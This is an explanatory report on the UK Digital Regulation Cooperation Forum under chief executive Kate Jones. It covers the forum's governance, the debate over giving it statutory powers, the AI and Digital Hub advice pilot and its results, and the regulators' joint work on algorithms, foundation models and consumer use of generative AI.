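# Kate Jones and the UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's Work on AI

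## Kate Jones's appointment and the case for coordinated regulation

Kate Jones, a lawyer and former British diplomat, has been chief executive of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) since May 2023. The forum is a voluntary body through which four UK regulators coordinate their work on digital services, including AI: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The forum does not make rules or take enforcement decisions. Its members keep those powers, so speeches by Jones and papers from the forum are not binding, and a joint statement by all four regulators only explains how they intend to use their existing powers.

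The UK needs such a body because of how it regulates AI. It has no general AI statute, and each regulator applies existing law to the AI products within its remit, meaning the subjects and firms over which it has legal powers. In 2023 the government published a white paper on this approach, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with AI principles for regulators to consider. The DRCF (2023) welcomed the white paper's recognition that regulators would have to coordinate closely in considering them.

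Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, an explainer for the trade publication PPC Land, sets out who covers what. The CMA enforces competition and consumer law, and since January 2025 it has also run a special regime for the most powerful digital firms. The ICO enforces data protection law and the rules on cookies and tracking. Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, search engines and services on which users share content. The FCA supervises financial services, including payments, loans and investments that firms sell online. (The ICO became the Information Commission, with a board at its head, on 30 September 2026. Its functions did not change and the old initials remain in use.)

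One product can fall within the remits of all four regulators. Rijo's example is a news site with a consent banner. The banner is a data protection matter for the ICO. If a dominant platform designs its consent screen to steer users' data towards itself and away from rivals, the CMA also has an interest in that screen. Scam advertisements on the site concern Ofcom, and also the FCA if they promote unregulated investments. An AI assistant that recommended savings accounts based on a customer's personal data would raise a similar mix of questions, and its maker would want to know that the regulators' answers were compatible.

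### The forum and the powers of its chief executive

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom launched the forum in July 2020. In the launch document, Ofcom's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, they said that online platforms posed "unique challenges" that called for closer cooperation. The FCA took part as an observer before becoming a full member in April 2021, according to the FCA's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*.

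The DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022) set out how the members run it. The heads of the four regulators set the direction, and one of them chairs the forum for a year at a time. They choose the forum's chief executive unanimously, for an initial period of two years, and the chief executive answers to them. The chief executive leads the core team, develops the programme of work, oversees its delivery and proposes a budget, but has no authority over the regulators. Decisions on strategy, policy and the workplan should be unanimous, and even a unanimous decision cannot compel a member or override its own decisions. Differences of opinion go to senior staff whom each regulator assigns to the forum's projects, and no one has a casting vote. A member can leave by giving notice that runs until the end of the current workplan or for three months, whichever is longer.

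The DRCF has modest resources. Its four member regulators fund it equally, and it says a small core team supports project teams of experts from those regulators. Rijo cites a May 2026 Institute for Government estimate of around 20 full-time staff.

Each autumn the forum issues a call for input, and the heads of the regulators agree a workplan by the end of April. The call for the DRCF's *2025/26 Workplan* (2025) drew 47 responses, 51% from industry and 41% from civil society and academia. On AI, respondents asked for consistency between regulators, work on AI assurance (ways of checking that a system does what its maker claims) and the involvement of more regulators. The forum undertook to develop a shared understanding of how each member's regime might apply to AI and to "identify and resolve any points of conflict". It was still setting itself this task nearly five years after its launch,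 so in 2025 a firm could not yet assume that the four regimes fitted together. That may reflect the speed at which AI products change as much as any slowness on the regulators' part.

### The appointment

The forum announced Jones's appointment on 4 April 2023, and she started on 2 May (DRCF, *Kate Jones appointed CEO*, 2023). She replaced Gill Whitehead, who had moved to Ofcom as group director for online safety, according to a second DRCF notice (2023). Whitehead had joined the forum in November 2021 after working at Google, Channel 4 and the BBC (Ofcom, *Gill Whitehead appointed Chief Executive of Digital Regulators Forum*, 2021).

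Jones qualified as a solicitor at Norton Rose, worked for the Foreign Office as a diplomat and as an international and human rights lawyer, and then directed the Diplomatic Studies Programme at Oxford University. Before joining the forum, she was a consultant and researcher on the governance of new technologies, with a focus on human rights law, according to *Kate Jones*, a biography on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She published on AI governance, disinformation, technical standards and the self-regulation of digital platforms.

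Jones was still chief executive in late 2026, well beyond her initial two years. The DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026) named her in that role on 13 August 2026, as did Rijo on 5 November.

### Jones's argument for coherence

Jones gave the fullest account of her case two months into the job, in *Remarks for Westminster eForum Policy Conference* (Jones, 2023). She said that effective regulation of the digital economy needs the knowledge that existing regulators already have of their sectors and markets. But the same situation now often falls to several regulators, so she proposed keeping them as they are and having them work out the overlaps together. She described three aims for the forum: coherence, by which she meant resolving potential tensions between the regimes; joint work on hard problems; and building up the regulators' skills.

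Her main example was an apparent conflict between competition and privacy around 2019 and 2020. Opening up the data that large platforms hold might help smaller rivals compete, but it might also expose people's personal information. The CMA and the ICO worked through the issues and published a joint statement in May 2021, and in Jones's account this removed the tension.

That claim is somewhat too strong. According to Rijo, the statement described competition and data protection as "complementary agendas", and it helps firms to hear this from both regulators at once. But a general statement cannot decide a particular case in which sharing more data would help competitors and harm privacy. As Jones told the conference, the two regulators also had to keep working on the subject. The DRCF later planned to update the statement during 2024/25 but did not, explaining in its next workplan that the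 timetable for new data protection legislation had changed.

Jones also claimed practical gains from cooperation where the regulators' remits overlap without conflicting. Ofcom and the ICO both deal with the safety of children and adults online, and the FCA and Ofcom both deal with fraud and illegal financial promotions, so the regulators in each pair can learn from each other's work. All four were studying emerging technologies together. On AI, she pointed to the forum's research on algorithms and to early planning for what became the AI and Digital Hub, its advice service for innovators.

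Jones called the forum the "connective tissue" between the regulators and said it was not itself a regulator, "let alone a super-regulator". She declined to discuss competition policy in detail, saying it was a matter for the CMA, and said the same of the other three regulators' subjects.

The emphasis had changed by 21 May 2025, when Jones spoke at an event held by the technology industry's trade association. Economic growth, which had not featured among the forum's aims in the 2023 speech, came first in *techUK pro-growth regulation report launch* (Jones, 2025). Jones argued that clear and proportionate rules make businesses confident enough to invest and consumers comfortable enough to try new products, and that a new technology needs both to spread. A forum that makes the rules of four regulators easier to read together would then contribute to growth by removing some of the doubt.

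This mechanism is plausible, but the speech contains little evidence for it. Jones quoted statements from the four regulators that growth was a priority, which show their intentions but not the effects of their rules. A clear rule can also be disproportionate and stop a product from reaching the market, and coordination between regulators does not determine how strict each should be.

The wording of the speech closely follows the foreword to the 2025/26 workplan, published a month earlier. In the foreword, Sarah Cardell, head of the CMA and the forum's incoming chair, also wrote of a "clear and proportionate regulatory environment" that would give confidence to businesses and consumers, and she tied this to the government's mission to drive growth. As chief executive, Jones answers to four regulators and presents the direction they have agreed, so the shift between 2023 and 2025 is not evidence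 that her personal views changed.

Jones asked firms only to comment on the workplan, attend the forum's events and tell regulators where they found the rules uncertain. Most of the commitments came from the forum's members, who aimed to be open and as clear as possible about their approach and were conscious of the need to reach smaller firms. Ten days earlier, Jones and the heads of the FCA and the ICO had met trade bodies to discuss regulatory uncertainty over AI.

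Officials from the regulators were firmer with business at a parliamentary breakfast in June 2026, which the forum hosted with the all-party parliamentary group on AI. Karen Croxson of the CMA said that using AI does not change a firm's legal obligations, and William Malcolm of the ICO warned against a "rush to market" mentality, according to the DRCF's account. Jones opened the event by supporting a sector-by-sector approach to AI, as she had in 2023, with the forum linking the areas of regulation. Charlotte Clark of the FCA described this approach in financial services, where the FCA does not write rules specific to AI and relies instead on frameworks such as the Consumer Duty, its general standard for how firms treat retail customers.

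Jones spent much of her earlier career in human rights law, but she did not mention it in either speech. The closest she came was her 2023 reference to citizens' right to privacy in their personal data. The forum's summary of her remarks in June 2026 does not mention human rights law either.

### The argument over statutory powers

The main objection to this model predates Jones's appointment. The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords examined the forum in a report of December 2021, *Digital regulation*. It thought the forum inadequate, though "a small step in the right direction". The forum had no basis in statute, no power to direct its members and no direct accountability to Parliament, and the committee thought it lacked a sufficiently rigorous process for resolving conflicts between regulators.

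Witnesses had also complained about who was missing from the forum. Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics, pointed out that the forum planned work on children's rights, but the Children's Commissioner, who has a statutory duty to represent children in England and Wales, had no seat. A research group at the same university thought the arrangement had concentrated power in the "big four" regulators. Kate Davies of Ofcom replied that expanding too quickly would make the forum less effective, and that regulators with narrower remits might not want to join the whole programme.

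Witnesses cited AI as an example of a regulatory gap. Mira Murati, then a senior vice-president at OpenAI, told the committee that there was a "huge void in regulation" of AI. Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the government's AI Council, was worried that each regulator had "gone very narrow" in handling effects of AI that arise in every sector, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

The committee wanted Parliament to turn the forum into a Digital Regulation Board, with a statutory basis, an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between its members. It also wanted duties on regulators to consult one another, legal routes for sharing information, wider membership and a joint committee of both Houses to scrutinise all digital regulation. It did not want to merge the regulators because it feared that a single body would be too large to manage.

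The forum had already told the committee that an overarching authority would create more bodies to coordinate and might duplicate scarce staff. The government rejected the proposal in March 2022. According to the House of Lords Library's summary of the response, ministers thought that a board with power to direct regulators could confuse the lines of independence and accountability, and that conflicts of remit and trade-offs between regulators were matters for the government and the legislature. A minister repeated the rejection in the Lords that July, though somewhat cautiously. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022), the government did "not currently support" a statutory body, partly because remits were changing so quickly.

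Both sides had a reasonable point about accountability. A choice between privacy and competition is political, and it is odd to give it to an appointed board. Yet Parliament legislates slowly, and regulators still have to act on the cases before them in the meantime. Each regulator is accountable for its own actions, but if two of them fail to agree, it is much harder to say who should be held accountable. The forum's chief executive is not an obvious candidate, because she reports to the regulators' heads and cannot instruct them. According to the House of Lords Library, the three founding members had themselves acknowledged "potential limitations of a voluntary approach" in April 2021 and suggested duties to consult and cooperate.

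Parliament has since provided some of this piecemeal. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for coordination between the CMA and other digital regulators, and the CMA has published memoranda with the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom on how to put this into effect. Information sharing apparently remained unsettled, since the DRCF planned to review the legal routes for it in 2025/26. The forum still has four members, but other regulators attend a quarterly roundtable, and their number rose from ten in 2023 to thirteen by 2025.

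The objection about gaps largely stands, and Jones has conceded it. In 2023 she said the forum "isn't a panacea". It does not extend the regulators' remits to every problem of the digital economy, and it cannot empower regulators outside its membership. Her defence was that a body without a statute can change direction as technology and law change. That is a good answer to the charge that the forum is too weak to keep up, but it does not help someone whose complaint falls within no regulator's remit. Regulators can discover such gaps by cooperating, but they need legislation to fill them.

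Ministers have continued to work through individual regulators. On 28 January 2026 the science and business secretaries, Liz Kendall and Peter Kyle, published a letter asking 19 regulators to each produce a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and report on progress every year. The list published by their departments, DSIT and DBT, in *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) includes the CMA, the FCA and the ICO, along with bodies far outside the forum's field, such as the Care Quality Commission and the Office of Rail and Road. It does not include Ofcom or the forum itself. The yearly reports should make it easier to see what each regulator is doing about AI, which partly addresses the Lords committee's concern about accountability. The regulators do not have to explain in them how their plans fit together, but the forum's members chose to do so for AI agents in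 a joint statement of 30 October 2026, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

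## Joint advice to innovators through the AI and Digital Hub

For a year from April 2024, the four regulators ran the AI and Digital Hub, a free advice service, through the forum. A firm with a new digital product could put one question to several regulators and get one written answer. Previously, it had to approach each regulator separately and work out how their answers fitted together.

The forum's members began by comparing the support they already gave innovators, including services at the FCA and the ICO, according to the DRCF's *Enabling Innovation* (2023). They then hired a design consultancy, EY Seren, which spent 12 weeks gathering the views of more than 60 innovators. Its findings appear in the DRCF's *Multi-agency Advice Service Final Recommendations Report* (2023). Firms complained that they had to "play diplomat" between regulators. Larger companies repeated the same conversation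 with each regulator, while start-ups struggled to find out which rules applied to them. Innovators wanted clear answers they could act on and assurance that asking a question would not lead to a penalty.

EY Seren had much weaker evidence of how many firms would apply. It put a trial application form online for five days, and nine people completed it while 16 gave up partway. The consultancy still saw "strong potential" in the service and recommended a pilot to measure demand. The forum's steering committee, however, worried that drop-in sessions would bring in more enquiries than the regulators could handle.

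The government announced the pilot on 19 September 2023, with more than £2 million of funding. The UK government's *New advisory service to help businesses launch AI and digital innovations* presented it as the multi-regulator sandbox that ministers had promised earlier that year. That description overstated what the Hub offered. In a regulatory sandbox such as the FCA's, a firm can test a product on real customers for a limited time under the regulator's supervision. The Hub gave written advice, but it offered no testing and relaxed no rules. Its advantage over a single regulator's sandbox was that one answer could cover several areas of law.

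The service opened on 22 April 2024. Jones called it "a step-change for the DRCF" and said it would give innovators the regulatory clarity to develop products with confidence, according to the DRCF (2024). She also told Entrepreneur UK, in an article the magazine labels as sponsored, that the Hub built on innovation services some of the regulators already had.

### How an application worked

Applicants filled in an online form describing their product, their question and how they met four criteria. The product had to be digital or use AI, be innovative, and benefit consumers, businesses or the UK economy. The question had to fall within the remits of at least two of the four regulators. In *Preparing for launch* (2024), the DRCF promised to read "innovative" broadly and include small improvements. But it said on the service's web page, *AI and Digital Hub*, that an approach already well established,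 perhaps in another market, might not qualify.

The regulators then had wide discretion over whether to take the question. According to the DRCF's guide for applicants, each regulator carried out its own due diligence, and they also considered whether the Hub had capacity, whether anyone was already investigating the product and whether the Hub was the right place for the query. If the question concerned only one regulator, they gave the applicant a contact there. They aimed to answer within eight weeks of formally accepting a question, not counting the time spent on this first review.

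A project group of policy and legal specialists from the four regulators wrote the answers, with one regulator leading on each. Every regulator involved had to approve the draft, so the advice came from the regulators and not from Jones. A board of directors from the regulators and the forum's central team met fortnightly to settle problems, according to the DRCF's report on the pilot, *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025).

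The applicant could ask for clarification of the answer but not for continuing support. It had five working days to identify anything confidential in the advice. The regulators then prepared a case study for publication, leaving out the firm's name if it wished. Other firms could check the published cases for their own question before applying.

The advice had little legal force. Under the DRCF's conditions for participation, it did not approve the product or bind the courts, and any regulator could later take a different position or start enforcement action. The firm could not advertise the advice as an endorsement. It could show the text to its lawyers and auditors, but needed the regulators' permission to show it to anyone else, such as a prospective investor.

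These conditions fell well short of what EY Seren's interviewees had wanted. The regulators promised to tell an applicant if its plans might break the law, but they could also pass the matter to another team within a regulator. A cautious firm might reasonably have asked a private lawyer instead. But the regulators were relying on the firm's own description of an often unfinished product, and they could not promise in advance to ignore a breach of laws they have a duty to enforce. Informal advice can still be useful on those terms, because the firm learns which rules the regulators think apply and what they would look at first.

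### A health forum and three regulators

One of the published cases, the DRCF's *AI and Online Forums* (2024), concerns a start-up with a discussion forum for people with particular health conditions. The start-up used AI and outside data analytics firms. It asked five questions, which the ICO, the CMA and Ofcom answered on 19 December 2024.

| The start-up's plan | ICO | CMA | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
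| Share aggregated health information with advertising technology firms | Get users' explicit consent, which existing cookie banners struggle to secure. Consider matching adverts to the page instead of the user. | Keep terms of use fair and clear. A breach of data protection law may also be an unfair commercial practice. | No advice |
| Target adverts using health information | Complete a data protection impact assessment first, and use as little personal data as possible. | Do not publish misleading adverts or exploit users' misfortune to sell to them. | No advice |
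| Let users interact safely | No advice | Tackle misleading content from businesses that use the forum. | Assess the risk of illegal content by mid-March 2025, and whether children are likely to use the forum by mid-April. |
| Make profiles public by default | Keep children's profiles private by default. Tell users what others can see. | Keep terms fair, and do not discourage users from choosing privacy. | Moderate content, handle complaints and consider age checks. |
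| Use AI to offer "best suggestions" on health | Justify the use of AI, and label suggestions as AI-driven and not professional medical advice. | Never falsely claim that a product cures illness. Disclose the use of AI and whether anyone qualified has reviewed the suggestion. | Assess whether the recommendation system could spread illegal content or content harmful to children. |

The start-up could have obtained much of this by writing to the three regulators separately. The reply lists which regulator wrote each paragraph, and each accepted responsibility only for its own. The joint format was most useful where one regulator's rules affected another's. For example, the CMA explained that consumer law can apply to a free service if users provide their data in exchange, so failing to tell them how the firm uses that data could breach both consumer and data protection law.

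The answer on AI suggestions shows this more clearly. The system chose suggestions by popularity and similarity, so it could promote a popular post that was medically wrong. The ICO recommended a label to reduce that risk, and added that consumer law would probably require more. The CMA then set out what users were likely to need to know, including the AI model's limitations. A firm that had written only to the ICO might have added the label and assumed that was enough.

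The regulators came closest to a single view on public profiles. The list doesn't attribute the last two paragraphs of that answer to any one regulator. In them, the regulators recommended private profiles for everyone to reduce both privacy and safety risks, and asked the firm to justify any other choice in its data protection and online safety assessments. This was a recommendation for adults, but the ICO treated private profiles as a requirement for children.

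The three regulators could not advise on medical regulation or liability for negligence, which may well be the most important questions for a product that makes health recommendations. They directed the firm to independent lawyers and to bodies such as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Some of EY Seren's interviewees had already said they needed answers from regulators outside the forum.

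Such advice also goes out of date quickly. Ofcom had published its main statement on illegal content only three days earlier, its guidance on children was still in draft, and Parliament had already passed the act that would replace the consumer regulations the CMA relied on.

### Results of the pilot

The Hub received 30 applications in the year it ran. Nine organisations received full answers and 11 received partial help. The other ten did not meet the criteria or did not proceed for other reasons, such as not staying in contact, but the DRCF did not say how many fell into each group. Most applicants were small or very small businesses, and most asked about AI. In April 2025 the DRCF had counted 17 organisations helped and expected nine case studies, according to its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025). The final figures were 20 organisations and eight case studies.

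The DRCF's *Case Studies* lists the eight cases. In one, a compliance platform asked about financial promotions that appear both online and on television, and the FCA and Ofcom answered. In another, a site for sharing intimate images asked about checking users' ages, and the question went to Ofcom and the ICO. Only one case, about defects in other companies' software, involved all four regulators.

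The Hub took between 93 and 169 days (about 13 to 24 weeks) to handle accepted applications, against a target of eight weeks. The forum gave several reasons: regulators were still writing relevant guidance, meetings were hard to arrange, applicants needed help to refine their questions, and each regulator had its own approval procedure. It nevertheless concluded that the advice was "timely", which its own figures do not support. A start-up deciding whether to launch may not be able to wait three to six months.

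The case studies were also late. The forum published the first on 10 February 2025 (DRCF, 2025), nearly ten months after the launch and less than two months before the pilot ended. Most applicants therefore had no earlier answers to consult, although case studies were supposed to be the main way the Hub would help firms it did not advise.

The forum commissioned an evaluation from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES), a consultancy. Users told CSES that they understood the rules better, felt more confident and had saved time and money. One said that without the Hub it would have launched in the UK without knowing the regulatory requirements. Another made the UK a priority market and put more resources into it. *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI*, a note by Whittaker for the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes Jones's conclusion that "regulation isn't a roadblock – it's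 a roadmap". She also cited a firm that said the advice had sped up its investment process.

These accounts are credible, but they come from firms that received help, and the forum did not quantify the savings. There is also no comparison with similar firms that relied on lawyers or a single regulator. With at most 20 users, one company's change of strategy can skew the overall result.

The pilot cost £1,269,248 from November 2023 to March 2025, including £256,009 in set-up costs. This was well below the government's £2 million, but it works out at about £63,000 for each organisation that received any help, or £141,000 for each full answer. Those averages are somewhat unfair to the Hub, because the money also paid for the case studies, the website and the evaluation, and a second year would not have had the same set-up costs. According to CSES, the work also built confidence between the regulators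 and gave them experience of advising firms informally.

Low take-up is harder to interpret. The forum blamed the timing of the launch and limited awareness of the service, and CSES thought the regulators should have seen the value of continuous promotion earlier. A marketing agency, 23Red, later ran a campaign that produced 3.1 million LinkedIn impressions and a 197% rise in web searches for the Hub. Applications increased noticeably, but the total was only 30. Some firms may not have heard of the Hub, some may have disliked its conditions, and others may not have had a question that spanned two regulators' remits. Some applicants did not know the law well enough to say what they needed to ask.

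The government wanted the trial to test take-up, feasibility and how innovators used the service. It showed fairly clearly that four regulators can write joint advice, but that they could not do it quickly under the pilot's procedures. The regulators had different attitudes to risk and found it difficult to agree wording across their remits, and the forum conceded that it had yet to achieve fully cohesive answers. Sharing rough drafts earlier helped, as did talking to applicants before accepting their questions. The pilot could not establish how many firms would use a well-publicised permanent service, and it was far too small to show an effect on economic growth.

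CSES recommended that the Hub continue on a modestly larger scale. It proposed sorting questions by topic, separating simple ones from complex ones, allowing more than eight weeks where necessary and helping applicants write their questions. It thought the best value would come from combining individual advice with other formats, such as short, intensive projects on a shared regulatory problem.

### The Thematic Innovation Hub

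On 10 October 2025, the day it published these results, the forum launched the Thematic Innovation Hub. The service was to provide "tailored regulatory advice on priority topics", according to *UK DRCF launches new Thematic Innovation Hub and publishes call for views* (2025), a notice from the law firm A&O Shearman. The hub's first topic was agentic AI, meaning systems that can act towards a goal with limited human direction.

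In practice the first series consisted of group discussion. By April 2026 the forum had run a call for views, a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables, in London and Edinburgh, according to the DRCF (2026). Jones said the new hub had maintained an active dialogue between industry and regulators. The forum published comments from participants including Salesforce and Skyscanner, both much larger than most of the companies that had applied to the pilot, and the co-founder of a firm called compostable.ai.

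Roundtables reach more firms for each hour of the regulators' time, and they let the regulators hear about a technology before settling their positions. But a start-up cannot use a roundtable, as it could the pilot, to find out whether its particular consent screen or health recommendation is likely to break the law. The forum does not mention any advice to individual firms in its account of the first series.

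The pilot closed in spring 2025. In October 2025 the forum said its new model would continue to offer informal advice, but it did not announce a new round of applications for that advice in either its report on the pilot or its April 2026 account of the thematic hub. Firms can respond to the forum's requests for views and attend its events. For advice on a specific product, they apparently have to go back to approaching regulators one at a time, for example through the support service Ofcom set up to help smaller firms comply with the Online Safety Act.

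## Joint work on algorithms and foundation models

In April 2022, a year before Kate Jones's appointment, the forum published two papers on algorithmic processing, its term for the processing of data by automated systems. The term covers both machine learning and simpler statistical models, such as the one the exams regulator Ofqual used to decide A-level grades in 2020. All four regulators backed the papers but noted in each that it did not indicate the current or future policy of any of them.

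The DRCF's *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022) identified six concerns shared by the regulators: transparency, fairness, access to information and services, resilience, people's autonomy and competition. The regulators thought much of the harm from algorithms was accidental. One of their examples was an algorithm that referred patients in the United States to specialist healthcare programmes. It used patients' healthcare costs over a year to measure how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs on average than white patients with the same chronic conditions, so the algorithm referred fewer black patients.

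A hospital or firm that buys such a system ready-made may not notice the flaw, because buyers often know little about how a system was built. The regulators also doubted that human review was a reliable safeguard, since reviewers can accept an algorithm's recommendation without really examining it. They suggested they might issue joint guidance, investigate cases together, help people seek redress and explore public registers of algorithms. They also raised the idea of a sandbox in which two or more regulators would offer advice and testing. The AI and Digital Hub later realised this idea only in part.

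The companion paper, the DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), dealt with how outsiders could check a company's algorithms. An audit might involve reading governance documents, testing a system's outputs or inspecting its inner workings. Outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, the regulators found few specific rules, and auditors could enter the market without any check on their quality. In the regulators' view, an audit without agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". Auditors also struggled to get access to systems, and firms did not always act on audit findings.

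The regulators asked for comments on six possible roles for themselves, including writing guidance for auditors, shaping audit standards and accrediting audit firms. They received 31 responses, according to the DRCF's *Response to Call for Input Submissions*. Respondents generally favoured guidance. Several warned that accreditation could be expensive for regulators and burdensome for audit firms, and some objected on security and privacy grounds to auditors sharing information with regulators. Many also wanted the forum to clarify what the law required of organisations that built or used algorithms. The two discussion papers could not do this because they had no policy status.

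### What the forum planned and what it published

The DRCF published its *2023/24 Workplan* (2023) five days before Jones started, so she spent her first year delivering a programme that others had written. The table compares the main AI plans in that workplan and in *Workplan 2024/25* (2024) with what the forum had reported by April 2025.

| Plan | Workplan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build common definitions of principles such as fairness | 2023/24 | A workshop and an article on fairness |
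| Explore the risks of generative AI | 2023/24 | A roundtable with firms using it, and an article in May 2024 |
| Research firms that audit algorithms | Both | Articles in September 2023 and July 2024, and a webinar in December 2024 |
| Hold workshops on AI transparency and accountability | 2024/25 | Work on transparency, but no mention of a workshop on accountability |
| Research how organisations adopt generative AI | 2024/25 | A survey of 750 developers and deployers, with no findings in the annual report |
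| Research consumers' use of generative AI | 2024/25 | A survey of 4,000 people |
| Publish a CMA and ICO statement on foundation models | 2024/25 | An article by two directors in March 2025 |
| Update the 2021 CMA and ICO statement on competition and data protection | Both | Not taken forward |

In her foreword to the 2024/25 annual report, Jones wrote that the forum had made significant strides, "exceeding expectations in our Workplan". This assessment is generous, given the last row of the table and the missing workshop on accountability. The DRCF also estimated that joint AI research had probably saved each regulator £200,000. It did not explain the calculation, but the four regulators probably do save money by commissioning one survey together instead of four separately.

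The work on auditing became less ambitious over time. The DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023) describes the regulators' capacity to examine algorithms. Ofcom, for example, employed close to 50 data science and machine learning experts, who had tried out a method for assessing software that estimates people's ages. The regulators were also interested in private auditors because some of them expected to rely on such firms in investigations, or to check that a company was keeping its promises about its systems. The forum then interviewed audit providers and published an account of the market in July 2024.

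For 2025/26, however, the DRCF planned to continue this research mainly by sharing knowledge among regulators in an internal group. None of its AI plans for 2023/24, 2024/25 or 2025/26 included accrediting auditors or setting joint audit standards. The respondents' warnings about cost may have been one reason. But in 2022 the regulators had identified the market's lack of agreed standards as a weakness they hoped to help fix, and research alone does not fix it. The forum's 2024/25 annual report does not attribute any new guidance or enforcement case to its AI workshops or its research on auditing.

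### Why foundation models divide the regulators' interests

Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that other firms can adapt to many uses. Training them takes large amounts of data, which again raises the tension between competition and privacy that the CMA and the ICO addressed in 2021.

Suppose a small company wants to build a chatbot to rival one from a large social media platform, but has nothing comparable to the platform's years of user posts and messages. If the platform shared them, the small company could train a better model and consumers would have more choice. But the posts and messages contain personal data, and the people who wrote them were talking to friends and may not expect an unfamiliar company to train a model on what they said. UK data protection law requires firms to be open about how they use personal data and to minimise how much they collect.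 Sharing the data also creates a security risk, because attackers can sometimes infer personal information from a model trained on it.

The platform might therefore refuse, citing its users' privacy. It could be right about the law and still be partly motivated by keeping a rival out. A paper published by the OECD (2024) describes how firms can exploit apparent tensions between competition and data protection law in this way, to the benefit of large, integrated platforms. If the CMA pressed for access without involving the ICO, it might push the platform into misusing personal data, while the ICO might see nothing wrong if it considered only the refusal.

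The CMA had already set out what it wanted from this market. After a first review in 2023, it published six principles for foundation models in April 2024. Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* lists them:

- access to key inputs
- a diversity of models
- enough choice in how to use them
- fair dealing, which rules out practices such as anti-competitive bundling
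- transparency about risks and limitations
- accountability of developers and deployers for outputs

The principles guide firms but do not create legal duties. Only the CMA endorses them. The principle of access is most likely to conflict with data protection.

Meta raised this problem in February 2025 in *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles*. Its policy director, Chris Yiu, called for work to clarify and reduce conflicts between competition principles and other rules, "especially data protection law", that hold back British AI companies. Meta had its own interest in the matter, since it develops foundation models, and the regulators had noted in 2022 that Facebook's data gave it an advantage over smaller firms in digital advertising. The question was still fair, and the CMA and the ICO had promised to deal with it.

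### The CMA and ICO article

The regulators published their joint position on foundation models as an article, not as the formal statement they had planned. In February 2025 an ICO director told a conference that a joint paper would explain what companies needed to do to comply with each regime, as Figueiredo (2025) reported in *AI foundation models' competition, privacy nexus to be outlined*. On 25 March, Stephen Almond of the ICO and Will Hayter of the CMA published the article on the forum's website. The forum later said its work on the subject had "culminated" in this article, which the law firm Osborne Clarke called a joint statement.

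*Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025) mainly addressed a belief among businesses that the regulators preferred certain ways of releasing a model. A developer can make a model open, letting anyone download and change some or all of its parts, or closed, keeping control of access. Many releases fall between the two. The two regulators neither endorsed nor opposed any approach, as long as the developer complied with the law.

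The regulators expected different safeguards for open and closed models. A developer that releases an open model trained on personal data loses control over what others do with it, so it should consider the consequences before release. It may use licence terms to require proper conduct, but must be able to show that they work in practice. The developer of a closed model can monitor and restrict use by technical means, and must give the businesses that deploy the model enough information about its training data and risks. Deployers of either kind of model need to know how the developer built it so they can check their own compliance with data protection and consumer law.

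Almond and Hayter wrote that data protection law can facilitate "fair and proportionate" data sharing, and that they would be concerned if businesses read the law too strictly in order to shield themselves from competition. The platform in the example above therefore could not refuse to share data just by citing privacy. But Almond and Hayter did not explain how much data it would have to share, in what form, or how the regulators would tell an honest refusal from a self-serving one. A company in that position would still need legal advice or further guidance from the two regulators.

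The article creates no new obligations, and neither the FCA nor Ofcom signed it. Much of it draws on positions the CMA and the ICO had already published separately, including the ICO's response to its 2024 consultations on generative AI. The legal requirements it mentions, such as designing data protection into a product from the start, already applied. It is therefore hard to credit the article with any change in guidance, and it does not cite an enforcement case that followed from the joint work. It is useful mostly for reassuring developers that choosing the kind of release one regulator seemed to favour would not in itself displease the other.

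On 23 July 2024, the CMA had also signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) with the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission. They signed as competition authorities. The ICO was not a party, so this was not the statement the forum had promised.

### Consumers and generative AI

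The forum's research on consumers started with *Consumer use and understanding of generative AI*, a report by Thinks Insight & Strategy published in July 2024. The FCA and the CMA commissioned it to inform their own work on AI, though the report states that it does not express the regulators' policy views. The research agency looked in particular at people seeking financial or debt advice. It found that consumers had some awareness of generative AI, but few understood in depth how it worked, and that consumers relied on shortcuts to decide how far to trust it.

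All four regulators then commissioned a larger study through the forum. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI*, published in April 2025, gathered data from 4,000 consumers. According to the DRCF, 92% had heard of generative AI, 75% had used it or seen it used in a search engine, and 70% wanted developers to do more to stop tools from producing harmful content.

The 75% figure includes people who had only come across an AI-written answer while searching for something else, so it does not show that three-quarters of consumers had chosen to use the technology. The study was also meant to measure how much harm people had suffered from errors, but the forum did not include a figure for this in its annual report. By late 2026 the results were more than a year and a half old, which is a long time in this market. The forum said the findings could help regulators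 identify and reduce barriers to AI adoption, but did not name any barrier that regulators had removed as a result.

In a newer project, the DRCF is asking what risks consumers will accept. Its *Call for Input* (2026), published on 3 June, put 28 questions to industry, academics, consumers and others. Answers on consumers' attitudes were due by 3 July, and those on possible remedies by 2 September. Some questions concern everyday trade-offs, such as whether people would tolerate an AI agent occasionally making a wrong purchase if it saved them time. The forum also asked whether regulators should impose strict liability, which makes a firm responsible for harm even if it was not at fault, and whether something like the FCA's Consumer Duty could protect people who use AI.

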